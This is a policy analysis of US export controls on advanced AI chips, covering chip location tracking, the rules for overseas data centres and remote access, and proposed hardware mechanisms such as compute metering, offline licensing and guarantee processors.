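The software works with the Hopper, Blackwell and Vera Rubin generations, but only the last two get cryptographic attestation, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). On Hopper chips, which include the H100 and H200, a dishonest operator could probably alter the program to report chips that aren't there. The H100 prototype suggests that Nvidia could close this gap with the attestation features Hopper chips already have.

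Fleet Intelligence began as a voluntary service, which made it almost useless against smugglers. In early November 2026, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had begun requiring new cloud companies in Southeast Asia to use it if they wanted to become official partners, who get preferred access to scarce chips. At that point Nvidia still didn't automatically receive location data from every customer using the software, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*.

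On 30 November, three days before Jensen Huang's Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, so that they could show BIS auditors which chips they had and where. It also promised to visit customers' sites after delivery. The requirement may not cover every foreign neocloud, since CBS News' *Nvidia expands chip export controls and tracking as Jensen Huang faces lawmakers* describes it as applying to "some" overseas providers.

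Nvidia says the tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre GPUs. That is fewer than the 136,000 processors Megaspeed alone reportedly imported, and the companies that volunteered for tracking are probably not the ones that smuggle. Nvidia gave no start date for the new requirement and didn't explain how auditors would verify a chip's location. TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes that Nvidia also disclosed no penalties for customers who refuse. Its strongest sanction is presumably to stop selling to them, which matters a great deal to a neocloud but much less to a front company that already has its servers.

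Nvidia would also be checking its own customers, and it loses sales when it finds a smuggler. An independent auditor or BIS would have less reason to overlook a suspicious reply. The June text of the Chip Security Act would let BIS verify locations itself and demand the necessary information from anyone in the supply chain.

### Feasibility, security and customers' trust

The industry's first objection was that tracking might not work. In July 2025 trade groups including the Semiconductor Industry Association asked Congress for a full review of technical feasibility before it passed what they called "burdensome" requirements. Eastland reports that Nvidia and other companies in an industry group had described chip tracking as untested and possibly infeasible. Nvidia's product has since addressed much of this objection. The bill's longer deadline and initial study address some of the rest,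 and the June text requires nothing that would need a redesigned chip.

The companies were right that nobody had tested the technology against serious opponents, and the experiments above didn't do so either. If BIS treated a valid reply as proof that a chip hadn't moved, a smuggler who could forge replies would be better off than before, because inspectors would go elsewhere. BIS could reduce this risk by visiting a few sites at random, even when all their chips reply.

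Tracking might also create new security holes. The chip has to accept messages from an outside server and use its most sensitive secret, a cryptographic key, to answer them. A bug in the code that does this could give an attacker a way in. Avellar and Grunewald propose keeping the key in dedicated secure storage and strictly limiting the connection between the location function and the rest of the chip. The Fleet Intelligence program is open source, so customers can inspect it.

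The collected data would still be a risk even if the chips were well designed. A list of where most of the world's AI chips are and who uses them would be valuable to spies and perhaps to saboteurs, and the June text would allow the Commerce Department to keep one. Delay-based checks could limit the damage, since they only have to confirm that a chip is within, say, 300 km of a landmark and don't require its street address.

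Foreign customers may also not want chips that report to an American company or the US government. Transformer describes the worry that they would turn to Huawei, which would undermine the White House's aim of making the world rely on American technology. Huawei can't supply many of them for now, because it struggles to make enough processors even for China, but the objection will become stronger if Huawei's output grows. The June text would have the Commerce Department consider easier export rules for chips with security mechanisms, which would give customers in places such as Malaysia a reason to accept the mechanisms.

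### China's backdoor charge

On 31 July 2025, China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged "backdoor" risks in its H20 chip. A backdoor is a hidden way for an outsider to get into a system. The regulator cited American lawmakers' calls for tracking features in exported chips. Nvidia replied that its chips had no backdoors or kill switches, and argued that building in either was a bad idea.

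Delay-based verification doesn't need a backdoor. The chip signs a random number, and the reply contains none of its owner's data or models. The regulator doesn't seem to have published any evidence of a backdoor in the H20, and the accusation was convenient for the Chinese government, which wants Chinese companies to buy Chinese chips.

Still, the Chinese government has some reason to be suspicious. A chip that answers an American server reveals that it is running and roughly where, and its owner can't easily be sure that later firmware won't make it reveal more. But anyone who buys Nvidia's chips already depends on Nvidia's firmware. Publishing the code and letting customers block everything except the signed reply would help reassure undecided buyers, though it probably wouldn't persuade Beijing.

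### Silent chips and remote users

A chip can respond to a landmark only while it has power and a network connection. It has neither in a shipping container or a warehouse, and investigations cited by Transformer found that smugglers typically divert chips in transit. A smuggled chip running in China wouldn't have to respond either, because a developer can train a model on machines with no internet connection. Location checks would therefore mostly show that a chip hasn't responded from where it should be, and would rarely show that it is in China.

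A chip can fail to report for innocent reasons, such as a breakdown or a delayed construction project. One study of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, cited by Avellar and Grunewald, found that operators replaced about 0.45% of them a year. At that rate, a fleet of 100,000 would lose 450 annually. An owner who reported 5,000 broken chips would stand out, but one who sold 50 and reported them as broken probably wouldn't, unless BIS asked to see the broken chips.

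To notice when a chip hasn't responded, BIS or the exporter also needs a list of the chips that should respond and a deadline for their first response. The June text allows the Commerce Department to keep such a list but doesn't require it to. In the Super Micro case, hundreds of millions of dollars' worth of servers allegedly went to China within a few weeks. If the deadline had been 30 days after delivery, most of those servers might have been gone before the first alarm. But the same buyer kept ordering for two years, so an alarm after the first few shipments could have stopped the later ones.

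Location checks don't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents an approved chip in a Malaysian data centre, the chip replies to the landmark server in Singapore in 3 milliseconds with a valid signature, just as it would if a local bank were renting it. To find out who is using the chip, BIS would need the cloud company's customer records.

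## Conditions on overseas data centres: from the AI Diffusion Rule to the remote-access rule

Chinese companies already rent chips abroad. The Wall Street Journal reported that in March 2025, four engineers from a Chinese company flew to Malaysia with suitcases full of hard drives to train AI models on about 300 rented servers with Nvidia chips. The chips stayed outside China, and US rules did not clearly forbid renting them.

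The US government has written two general sets of terms for overseas data centres. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 would have let operators buy more chips if they met security standards. Under a rule that took effect in November 2026, the supply of chips to a data centre depends on who its customers are.

### The AI Diffusion Rule's tiers and caps

BIS issued BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) in the last week of the Biden presidency. It required a licence to send advanced AI chips anywhere in the world, and sorted countries into three tiers:

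- 18 close allies had almost unrestricted access.
- China, Russia, Iran and other countries under a US arms embargo had none.
- Every other country, including India, Israel, Poland and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), had a cap of 790 million TPP until the end of 2027, or about 50,000 H100s.

Hughes Hubbard & Reed's *Navigating New US AI Controls* (2025) compares the AI Diffusion Rule's country caps to the Allies' rationing in the First World War. Companies in the same country would have competed for a share of its cap.

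A company could escape the cap by becoming a "validated end user". BIS vets such an operator once and then lets it receive chips without a licence for each shipment. BIS's *Expansion of Validated End User Authorization* (2024) had opened this programme to data centres a few months earlier, and the Diffusion Rule split it into universal and national status. Companies from the United States and its close allies could apply for universal status, which let them build data centres in most of the world. They had to keep at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier and no more than 7% in any one country outside it. Companies from the middle tier could apply for national status, which covered one country at a time. Hughes Hubbard & Reed calculated that a company with national status could get more than six times the cap for its whole country.

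In return, operators had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's strictest cybersecurity standard for cloud services that handle unclassified data. They also had to guard their buildings, control who could get near the chips, screen their staff, limit their dependence on Chinese suppliers and report regularly to BIS. An operator that broke these conditions could lose its status, and with it the right to further chips.

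The rule also covered model weights, because a thief who copies them gets the trained model without needing the chips used to train it. Companies would have needed a licence to export the weights of a closed model trained with 10^26 operations or more. Published weights were exempt, since anyone could download them.

These terms made access to chips depend on conduct more than any other US chip rule has. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* describes the aim as giving access to those who accept "certain safety and security mitigations", but nearly all the conditions concerned security. An operator with excellent physical and computer security could still have rented its chips to a developer who never tested a model for dangerous abilities.

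### Why nobody had to comply

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. On 13 May, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it in the meantime. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) argued that the requirements would have stifled American innovation. Nvidia, other technology companies and several allies had also objected to the rule.

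The allies' objection to the caps was reasonable. Poland belongs to NATO and the EU, yet the rule limited how many chips it could buy, while neighbouring Germany faced no limit. BIS could have removed the caps and kept the security conditions, but it dropped both.

Replacing the AI Diffusion Rule took 18 months. In July 2025 officials had a draft that covered only Malaysia and Thailand and didn't settle the security conditions for overseas data centres, according to Bangkok Post's *US plans AI chip curbs on Malaysia, Thailand over China concerns*. BIS sent a different rule to the White House for review on 26 February 2026 and withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026).

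The Diffusion Rule had still not been formally repealed, as Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026) notes, and exporters weren't sure which of the older controls still applied. On 31 May 2026 BIS settled one of these questions by confirming that a Chinese company's subsidiary still needs a licence to receive advanced chips wherever it is located, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026). The guidance was about receiving chips, so it didn't clearly cover a subsidiary that rented them.

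### The approvals for the UAE and Saudi Arabia

Without a general rule, the US government negotiated terms deal by deal. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told lawmakers in June 2025 that allies could buy AI chips if an "approved American data centre operator" ran them and an approved American company provided the cloud service.

In the best-known approvals, the Commerce Department in November 2025 allowed exports to two non-American companies, G42 in the UAE and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each could buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips. If each chip has a TPP of 54,000, the figure National Law Review (2026) gives for the B300 processor, each company could buy about 1.9 billion TPP, more than twice the Diffusion Rule's cap for the entire UAE.

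The department said that both approvals depended on strict security and reporting requirements, but it doesn't seem to have published them. The Diffusion Rule was clumsy, but its conditions were public. Some of G42's earlier commitments are also public. It agreed to remove Chinese equipment from its systems, and in 2024 it accepted security terms, backed by the US and UAE governments, as part of an investment by Microsoft. Outsiders know who may receive the chips and roughly how many, but not who inspects the buildings, which customers G42 and Humain must turn away, or what happens after a breach.

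Holland & Knight reads the November 2026 rule as requiring a licence for the UAE unless a deal involves only preapproved companies. Steptoe's *BIS Targets Data Center Remote Access and Imposes Steeper Requirements on Foundries* (2026) also lists the UAE as an exception to the presumption of approval that most of its neighbours get.

### The limit of 12 million TPP

BIS released the new rule on 15 November 2026, and it took effect four days later. BIS's press release (2026) describes the rule as "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. This is a strange thing for an agency to say about its own rule, and WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) takes it as a sign that the government was divided.

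An exporter now needs a licence to send advanced AI chips, or servers containing them, to any data centre outside the United States that it knows will provide more than 12 million TPP of computing power to companies from China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. National Law Review works out how much hardware that is:

| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed the limit |
| --- | --- | --- |
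| Nvidia H100 or H200 | 15,832 | 758 |
| AMD MI325X | 20,919 | 574 |
| Nvidia B200 | 36,000 | 334 |
| Nvidia B300 | 54,000 | 223 |
| Rack of 72 B300s | 3,888,000 | 4 |

The 758 H100s fit in 95 servers and draw about one megawatt. In May 2025, BIS had told exporters to look closely at data centres above ten megawatts. If the 300 servers in Malaysia each had eight H100s, their combined TPP was about 38 million, about three times the new limit.

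At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s working on 16-bit numbers for a year perform

758 × (9.89 × 10^14) × 0.4 × (3.15 × 10^7 seconds) ≈ 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP,

which is just under the EU's threshold of 10^25. The answer is about the same for any other chip in the table, because TPP is speed multiplied by bit length. With 8-bit numbers it doubles.

A company that stays just below the limit would therefore need more than ten years to reach 10^26 operations on 16-bit numbers, so it couldn't train one of the largest models. But it could train a good model such as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek reported that the training took about 2.8 million GPU-hours on H800s, which calculate as fast as H100s, so 758 H100s could repeat it in about five months. The company would also have plenty of computing power for distillation.

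### Linked data centres

BIS adds up the computing power in "linked data centers" to stop companies from splitting a large rental among several buildings. Steptoe quotes the definition, which covers sites whose networks let them "share resources, balance workloads, and replicate data as a unified whole". A digital link is enough, so a large cloud company's sites will often count as one data centre.

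It is less clear whether chips rented by different companies should be added together. If 20 Chinese start-ups each rented 50 H100s in the same data centre, their combined total would exceed the limit, although each would be far below it alone. BIS's wording refers to "companies" in the plural, which suggests adding them up, but Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) describes the question as open.

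The limit seems to leave a gap, because BIS applies it to data centres rather than customers. A Chinese company could rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers without any of them exceeding the limit. Training one model across ten sites over ordinary internet connections would be slow, but the company could run separate experiments at each site or use the 7,000 chips to answer its users' questions. If BIS finds out, it can write to individual suppliers to tell them they need a licence.

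### Parent companies and customers' customers

A customer counts as Chinese if it or its ultimate parent is headquartered in China. A Singapore company whose ultimate parent is headquartered in Shenzhen therefore counts, even if all its staff and users are in Singapore.

The rule also covers computing that someone else does for a Chinese company. Its introduction gives the example of a customer from an unrestricted country that trains models for a Chinese company, helps to train them, or provides it with models. If a Thai software firm rents 1,000 H100s to adapt a model for a bank in Shanghai, the data centre's suppliers need a licence. The part about providing models could be very broad. If a European developer has a thousand corporate customers for its chatbot and a few are Chinese, it is unclear from the rule how much of the developer's computing would count.

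A chip seller must find out how the data centre it supplies checks its own customers, including whether Chinese owners indirectly control any of them. If the data centre can't or won't provide enough information, BIS presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use. This may be the most effective part of the rule. A seller needs a licence only if it knows where the computing power will go, so it might otherwise prefer not to ask. Now a seller that doesn't ask can lose the defence that it didn't know. But the seller still relies on documents, and a data centre could fake its customer list, just as people have glued serial numbers onto dummy servers.

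A data centre that bought its chips legally still needs its own licence if it later takes on Chinese customers above the limit, even if another company imported the chips.

Data centres that already had such customers must obtain a licence by 17 February 2027, 90 days after the rule took effect. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer points out that applying by then isn't enough. The agencies' time limit for deciding an application is also 90 days, so even an operator that applied on the first day might not get an answer in time.

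### The exemption for recommender systems

Chinese companies can rent any amount of computing power for "commercial recommender systems", which choose products or posts to show to users, as long as the supplier reports the arrangement to BIS. The system must do nothing else, and it can't generate text, images or software. BIS argues that recommenders don't pose the same threat to national security.

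The exemption spares Chinese shopping and social media companies, which may be the largest users of computing power in the region. It is also the easiest part of the rule to abuse, since the same chips can rank videos during the day and train a language model at night. Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that one passage in the rule's introduction contradicts the exemption by giving operators that serve recommender systems only 90 days before they need a licence. Katten advises anyone who wants to use the exemption to confirm first that it is available.

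### Five more countries, and the end of the Diffusion Rule

Sending advanced AI chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil now requires a licence, whoever the data centre's customers are. BIS considers the risk of diversion in these countries unacceptable. It reviews each application on its merits, taking into account how well the country enforces export controls. The Commerce Department can add more countries. It also warned that countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions or tighter limits on chips.

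Recipients with an American headquarters or parent are exempt. Their suppliers instead send BIS a monthly report that includes the companies involved, their ultimate parents, and the number and TPP of the chips. BIS will therefore know which chips American companies have received in these countries since November, though it has no comparable list for earlier deliveries.

The same rule formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. According to The National Law Review, BIS removed the country tiers, the control on model weights and the validated end-user status for data centres. It kept the worldwide version of the foreign direct product rule for AI chips. The government has therefore dropped the part of the Diffusion Rule that rewarded operators for good security. The new licences could include security conditions, but the new rule sets no general standard like FedRAMP High.

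### What a cloud provider can see

The new rule relies on data centres to know their customers. A provider can learn a good deal about its customers from running its business, but not necessarily what they use the computing for.

| What the provider can observe | What it can work out | What it can't tell |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Name, address and payment details | Who signed the contract | Whether the customer is acting for someone else |
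| Number and type of chips, and rental time | The most computing the customer could have done | How much went into any one model |
| Power use and traffic between chips | Whether the work looks like training | What the model is learning to do |
| Volume and destination of outside traffic | Where some of the users probably are | The contents, if the customer encrypts them |

A large training run usually keeps every chip busy for weeks, with regular bursts of traffic between them. A chatbot's workload tends to rise in the morning and fall at night. These patterns have become less reliable for telling training from serving users, because a model trained with reinforcement learning spends much of its training time writing answers, as it would for users. Outside traffic can also be misleading. The engineers who flew to Malaysia brought their data on disks, so a provider that monitored only its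 internet connection would not have seen the data arrive.

To learn more, the provider would have to read the customer's code or data. Most contracts forbid this, and many customers would leave a provider that did it. Often the provider can't read them anyway, since a customer may rent whole machines and install all the software itself, or use the H100's trusted execution environment, which prevents the operator from reading the code and data inside it.

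The limit of 12 million TPP works well here because a provider can check it against its own rental records. The ownership test is harder to apply because shell companies can hide a Chinese parent, but banks face the same problem and catch at least the careless cases. The recommender exemption works badly because it depends on what the software does. Katten advises providers to get written statements from customers about how they will use the chips, and to sign contracts that allow audits and suspension. Dishonest customers will also accept these terms, so a provider that wants to catch them has to use its audit rights.

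### The customer-identification rule that was never finished

The United States once tried to make its cloud companies check their customers. In January 2021, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to write a rule requiring these checks, mainly because foreign hackers were renting American servers. President Biden added AI to the plan in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110.

A rule the department proposed in January 2024 would have required American providers and their foreign resellers to verify foreign customers' identities and keep details such as their addresses, payment methods and IP addresses. They would also have had to report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model that could help with cyberattacks. Cloud companies complained about the cost and about losing foreign customers who valued their privacy. The department never issued a final rule.

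The omission matters more now, because the November 2026 rule doesn't cover data centres in the United States. National Law Review explains that chips in an American data centre have never been exported, so BIS has no export to license. A Chinese company that loses access to 1,000 H100s in Johor could apparently rent 1,000 in Virginia. American authorities could investigate the Virginia provider more easily than one in Malaysia, but no general rule requires the provider to find out who its customer's parent company is.

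### Whether BIS can regulate a service

US export law covers goods, software and technology. A company that rents computing power receives none of these, and BIS used to advise that the service "would not be subject to the EAR", the US export regulations. WilmerHale adds that BIS had pressed Congress to pass the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to remote use. This request suggests that BIS doesn't already have that power. Li's *US extends AI chip controls to cloud access* reports that the House passed the bill by a large majority in January 2026, but the bill hasn't become law.

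The best defence of the rule is that it regulates chips rather than rentals. BIS has long been able to forbid the export of an item because of how the buyer will use it. An ordinary pump, for example, needs a licence if the exporter knows it will go to a chemical weapons plant. BIS's regulations also treat a change in an item's use as a transfer, even if the item does not move. On this reading, a data centre transfers its chips when it starts to serve Chinese customers above the limit.

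This works well for new shipments, since an exporter who knows what a data centre will do is in much the same position as the seller of the pump. It applies much less clearly to chips that a Malaysian company bought legally in 2024 and still owns. WilmerHale notes that the rule doesn't identify which prohibition an operator would break by continuing to serve its existing customers without a licence after 90 days. The stated penalty is "future export restrictions", which may mean only that BIS will refuse the operator new chips. BIS can probably do that anyway, and few operators could ignore the threat.

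BIS also claims that much of this was already illegal. In October 2023, BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) began to require a licence for chips sent "for an entity" with a Chinese headquarters or parent. BIS now argues that this requirement always covered chips for a data centre where such a company uses more than half of the computing power, and it urges violators to report themselves. The test has no minimum size, so it would have covered even a data centre with 100 H100s.

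Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) calls BIS's claims about past rentals "contestable", which seems too mild. Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance* describes a May 2025 policy statement in which BIS treated chips for data centres that train models for Chinese companies as a warning sign of possible weapons or military intelligence work. It would have been odd for BIS to call this a warning sign if it believed that large rentals of this kind were already illegal. A company that followed the published advice would have a good defence against a fine.

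The courts may never settle the dispute. The Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies normally challenge federal rules, doesn't apply to most export controls, so a challenger would have to show that BIS had gone beyond its powers altogether. Anyone who will need BIS to approve chip exports also has a strong reason not to sue. Congress could resolve much of the dispute by giving BIS clear authority over remote access, in the defence bill or in a separate law.

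### Objections from providers and host countries

Providers mainly object that they can't comply in time. Existing contracts may not let a data centre ask who its customers' customers are, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer expects operators to need new terms with both groups. Providers also have to track, across all their sites, the TPP that restricted companies use. BIS hasn't defined the "significant volume" that obliges an existing data centre to get a licence. BIS could deal with most of these complaints by changing the rule's drafting and deadlines after public comments close on 19 January 2027.

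The host countries' deeper grievance is unequal treatment. A Malaysian telecom company now needs a licence from Washington for a single server with eight H100s, while an American cloud company can import thousands into the same industrial park without a licence if it files a monthly report. The exemption makes sense for enforcement, because BIS can punish an American company much more easily than a foreign one. It also gives American companies a big advantage in five growing markets, which is close to what Lutnick described in 2025.

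Malaysia ended up on the list despite trying to avoid it. In July 2025 it began to require permits for American AI chips entering or leaving the country, according to Wong's *Malaysia Tightens Rules on Movement of U.S.-Made AI Chips*. At about that time, its trade ministry told Bloomberg that clear and consistent policies were essential for the industry. Singapore proposed licences for major data centres and cloud providers in 2026, according to Telecompaper's *Singapore proposes licensing regime for major data centres and cloud providers*, though mainly to make them more resilient and have them report incidents. BIS has almost no staff of its own in these countries, but it could use such national systems to check customers there. Countries would be more likely to help if doing so could get them removed from the list, but the rule sets out no procedure for that.

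BIS can reply that renting to Chinese companies was a large part of the region's business. National Law Review reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand suddenly became some of the world's biggest importers of AI chips after the United States restricted sales to China. Some of those chips serve local customers and American cloud companies, and nobody has published a reliable breakdown by customer.

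### Adding safety conditions to a licence

Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) concludes that the government can now require licences based on services that companies provide with controlled chips. These licences could in principle carry safety conditions. BIS might license a data centre on condition that any customer who rents more than 12 million TPP shows that it has a safety framework and has tested its previous models for dangerous abilities. The provider would keep the documents for inspection and cut off any customer whose documents had expired. The limit is already about right for this purpose, since a year's computing just below it falls slightly short of the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

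The legal basis might be less of an obstacle than it seems. Export controls have to serve national security or foreign policy. BIS justifies the new rule partly by the danger that advanced models could help people develop weapons of mass destruction or carry out cyberattacks, the same abilities that evaluators test for.

But a provider couldn't judge the tests, so it would have to accept a certificate from an auditor or a government institute. The provider also couldn't easily tell whether the customer was training the kind of model that the certificate described. Like any condition on an export licence, this one wouldn't affect developers that train their models in the United States.

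The rule also has a different purpose. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) states that the restrictions will "undermine the ability" of companies from countries of concern to train advanced models on American chips. A Chinese developer therefore has no reason to expect an excellent safety record to earn it a licence, although officials could consider that record in the case-by-case review. The validated end-user programme would have been a better starting point, because it offered operators more chips for meeting a published standard, to which BIS could have added model testing. BIS abolished the data-centre version of the programme in the same rule.

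## Chips that measure or limit their own use

A cloud provider can count the chips a customer rents, but it usually can't tell what they compute. The chip is a better place to check, since every calculation happens inside it. A hardware-enabled mechanism is a function in or beside a chip that reports on or limits how the owner uses the chip. It would work the same way on a rented chip in Malaysia and on a developer's own chip in Virginia, which export licences don't cover. It could also make access to compute depend on safe conduct, if someone can define safe conduct in terms that a chip or a licensing office can check.

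### Metering

Modern AI chips already count much of what they do. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, lists counters on the H100 for floating-point operations, memory accesses, power use and traffic over its fast links. Engineers normally use such counters to find out why a program runs slowly. A regulator could use them like this:

1. The chip creates a secret key and a matching public key, and its owner registers the public one with the regulator.
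2. While the chip works, a protected meter adds up its operations.
3. At regular intervals the chip signs the total with its secret key.
4. The owner sends in the signed reports. The regulator checks the signatures and adds up the figures for all the owner's chips.

O'Gara and colleagues, whose report came out of an August 2024 workshop of specialists in hardware security, machine learning and policy, call this kind of metering "compute accounting". Suppose a developer's 20,000 H100s run for 100 days at 40% utilisation. Their metered use adds up to about 6.8 × 10^25 operations, so no model trained only on those chips in that time can have crossed the American threshold of 10^26. A total above the threshold would prove much less. The same is true of a cloud bill, but metering also covers chips the developer owns.

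Link-traffic counters can show that a chip exchanged a lot of data, as it would in a large training run, but not how many other chips took part. No counter records whether a developer tested a model for dangerous abilities. *Resourced Authority* (2026), a theoretical paper on controlling AI agents, argues more generally that attestation can confirm only quantities that a meter records, such as operations, running time or tokens.

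James Petrie, who has designed a licensing system for chips, prefers to count clock cycles, the basic time steps of a processor, because they are easy to track and relatively hard to falsify. But the clock keeps running while a chip waits for data, so a regulator who assumed full speed in every cycle would overstate the work of a chip at 40% utilisation by a factor of two and a half.

Measurements such as power draw and network traffic can also help distinguish AI training from other work. Ansari reports that classifiers using such data identified training with 95% accuracy across ten kinds of model. This is one of the few measured results in the field, but the users were cooperative. Nobody has systematically tested the method against people who disguise their workloads.

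A regulator who receives the reports learns how heavily a company used its chips and when, which could reveal the start of a big training run. Quarterly totals would reveal less than daily ones. The regulator also needs a complete list of the company's chips, or the company could leave some out. The H100's existing counters are unreliable if the chip's owner is dishonest. Ansari considers them the weakest basis for metering, because software can reach them through the chip's firmware and their designers never meant them to withstand tampering.

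### Offline licensing

A meter can enforce a limit if the chip slows down or stops when it reaches a set amount of use. In offline licensing, an authority decides how much work each chip may do. The licence is a small computer file, unrelated to an export licence.

1. The authority writes a licence that names one chip and a quantity of work, such as 10^21 operations, and signs it with a secret key.
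2. The owner loads the licence onto the chip. The chip needs no internet connection, so this also works in data centres that keep their machines offline for security.
3. The chip checks the signature against the authority's public key, which the chipmaker has stored where nobody can change it. It also checks that the licence carries its own ID and a higher serial number than the last one, so that the owner can't copy or reuse a licence.
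4. The meter subtracts the chip's work from the allowance.
5. When the allowance runs out, the chip slows down or stops until the owner loads a new licence.

An H100 at 40% utilisation performs about 10^21 operations in a month. A thief who stole a chip with an unused licence for that many operations would get roughly a month of normal use from it. Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at the research organisation RAND proposed a version in which the chip falls to 1% of its performance once the licence runs out, so a smuggler with 10,000 chips would have the computing power of 100. Intel has sold a similar service, On Demand, which uses licences to unlock features on processors that customers already have.

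A chip's owner controls which messages reach the chip and could block a remote command to stop. Petrie, Aarne and colleagues (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, therefore regard a licence that expires as the only reliable kind of remote off-switch.

Licensing reveals little to the authority beyond how fast each chip uses up its allowance, but this can still rule out some training runs. If the authority has licensed a developer's chips for 5 × 10^25 operations in total, those chips can't have been used to train a model with 10^26. The chip has no information about how many other chips it works with or whether anyone has evaluated the model. But the authority can ask about both before it signs the next licence, and can refuse to renew if the developer has skipped an evaluation or failed an audit. A company would then have to act safely to keep using even the chips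 it already owns. The authority could also refuse every licence for a particular country, which would make the system another way to deny compute.

The extra circuits might take up little of the chip. Petrie's design spreads up to 10,000 security blocks across the chip, each of which checks licences and controls some essential part of the processor. At 40,000 transistors each, 10,000 blocks would use 400 million transistors, or 0.5% of the H100's 80 billion. Ansari suspects this estimate is too low, because smartcards and payment terminals need considerable extra circuitry to protect their keys.

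### The guarantee processor

The flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or FlexHEG, is the most ambitious of these designs. David "davidad" Dalrymple developed the original concept, and ARIA, a British government research agency, commissioned a three-part report on it. Petrie and colleagues describe two main components. A guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and the outside world, where it can read the data and instructions going in and out. A sealed enclosure around the chip and the processor detects attempts to break in.

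With access to the traffic, the guarantee processor could work out how much computation went into a particular model. Petrie and Aarne (2025), in *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, sketch how:

1. Every chip restarts with an empty memory, and its guarantee processor opens a log with a new session number and a count of zero.
2. When a chip sends data to another chip, its guarantee processor attaches the log.
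3. The receiving processor adds any sessions that are missing from its own log. If it already has a session, it keeps the higher count.
4. When a finished model leaves the cluster, a guarantee processor adds up the counts and signs a certificate.

The separate counts prevent double counting. Suppose one chip performs 2,000 operations and sends the result to a second chip, which performs 1,000 more and sends its result back. With a single running total, the second chip would send back a count of 3,000, and the first would add that to its own 2,000 and get 5,000. The log instead lists 2,000 for one session and 1,000 for the other, which gives the correct total of 3,000. Each entry takes 28 bytes, so a log covering a million chips would take about 28 megabytes.

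A developer could still try to cheat by bringing in a half-trained model disguised as ordinary data. Petrie and Aarne suggest having an auditor inspect incoming data or making the developer wait before using it. If the system stopped every run at 10^26 operations and imposed a three-month delay, a developer would need about 30 months to reach 10^27 in stages.

The certificate could state that a model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train without revealing the exact figure or anything about the model's design. Because the guarantee processors also control which chips can decrypt each other's data, they could certify the size of the cluster. They could show that a particular evaluation ran on a particular model before release, as in attested evaluation, or block further training if the developer skipped the test. A developer could also account for all the work its data centre did in a month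 to prove that none of it went into a secret model.

The guarantee processor could check that the AI chip does what its owner declares by repeating a random sample of the chip's calculations. If 1% of the results were false, a sample of 500 would have a 99% chance of including at least one false one. The guarantee processor could be much slower than the chip it checks, because it would repeat only a sample.

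But monitoring a chip cannot settle some safety questions. A search for flaws in a computer system looks the same whether the user wants to repair them or exploit them. A developer might also build one large system from several models that each stay below a limit. Dalrymple originally proposed that the chip enforce a set of rules automatically, without reporting anything. Petrie and colleagues concluded that this was probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because nobody can define safety precisely enough or justify that much trust in untested hardware. They expect early versions to need occasional physical inspections, and therefore a register of the chips' owners and locations.

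The enclosure is also difficult to build because it has to let out up to 1,200 watts of heat from a single Nvidia B200 while keeping tools out. Sealing a whole rack would be easier than sealing each chip, but chips break. At an annual replacement rate of 0.45%, which was found for one group of Nvidia GPUs, a rack of 72 chips would have a 28% chance of needing at least one replacement within a year. The owner would then have to break the seal or do without the chip. Encryption would also use some of the chips' computing power. Petrie and Aarne estimate that encrypting all the traffic on an H100's fast links would take about 3% of its computing power, and encrypting its memory traffic about 11%.

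### Limits on links between chips

A chipmaker could restrict how many chips work together instead of measuring computation. O'Gara and colleagues describe two versions. In a fixed set, each chip communicates quickly with a group of chips chosen in advance and very slowly with everything else. With an adjustable cap, chips check each other's cryptographic identities before they exchange data, and an authority can raise or lower the number of chips allowed in a group.

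A limit of this kind establishes the maximum size of a cluster, and so limits the compute available for a single training run. In a year, 256 H100s at 40% utilisation can perform about 3.2 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU's threshold. Outsiders need to know only the cluster's size to verify the limit. It provides no information about evaluations, but it would barely affect a company that uses a model to answer customers' questions, because separate small clusters can each run a copy of the model.

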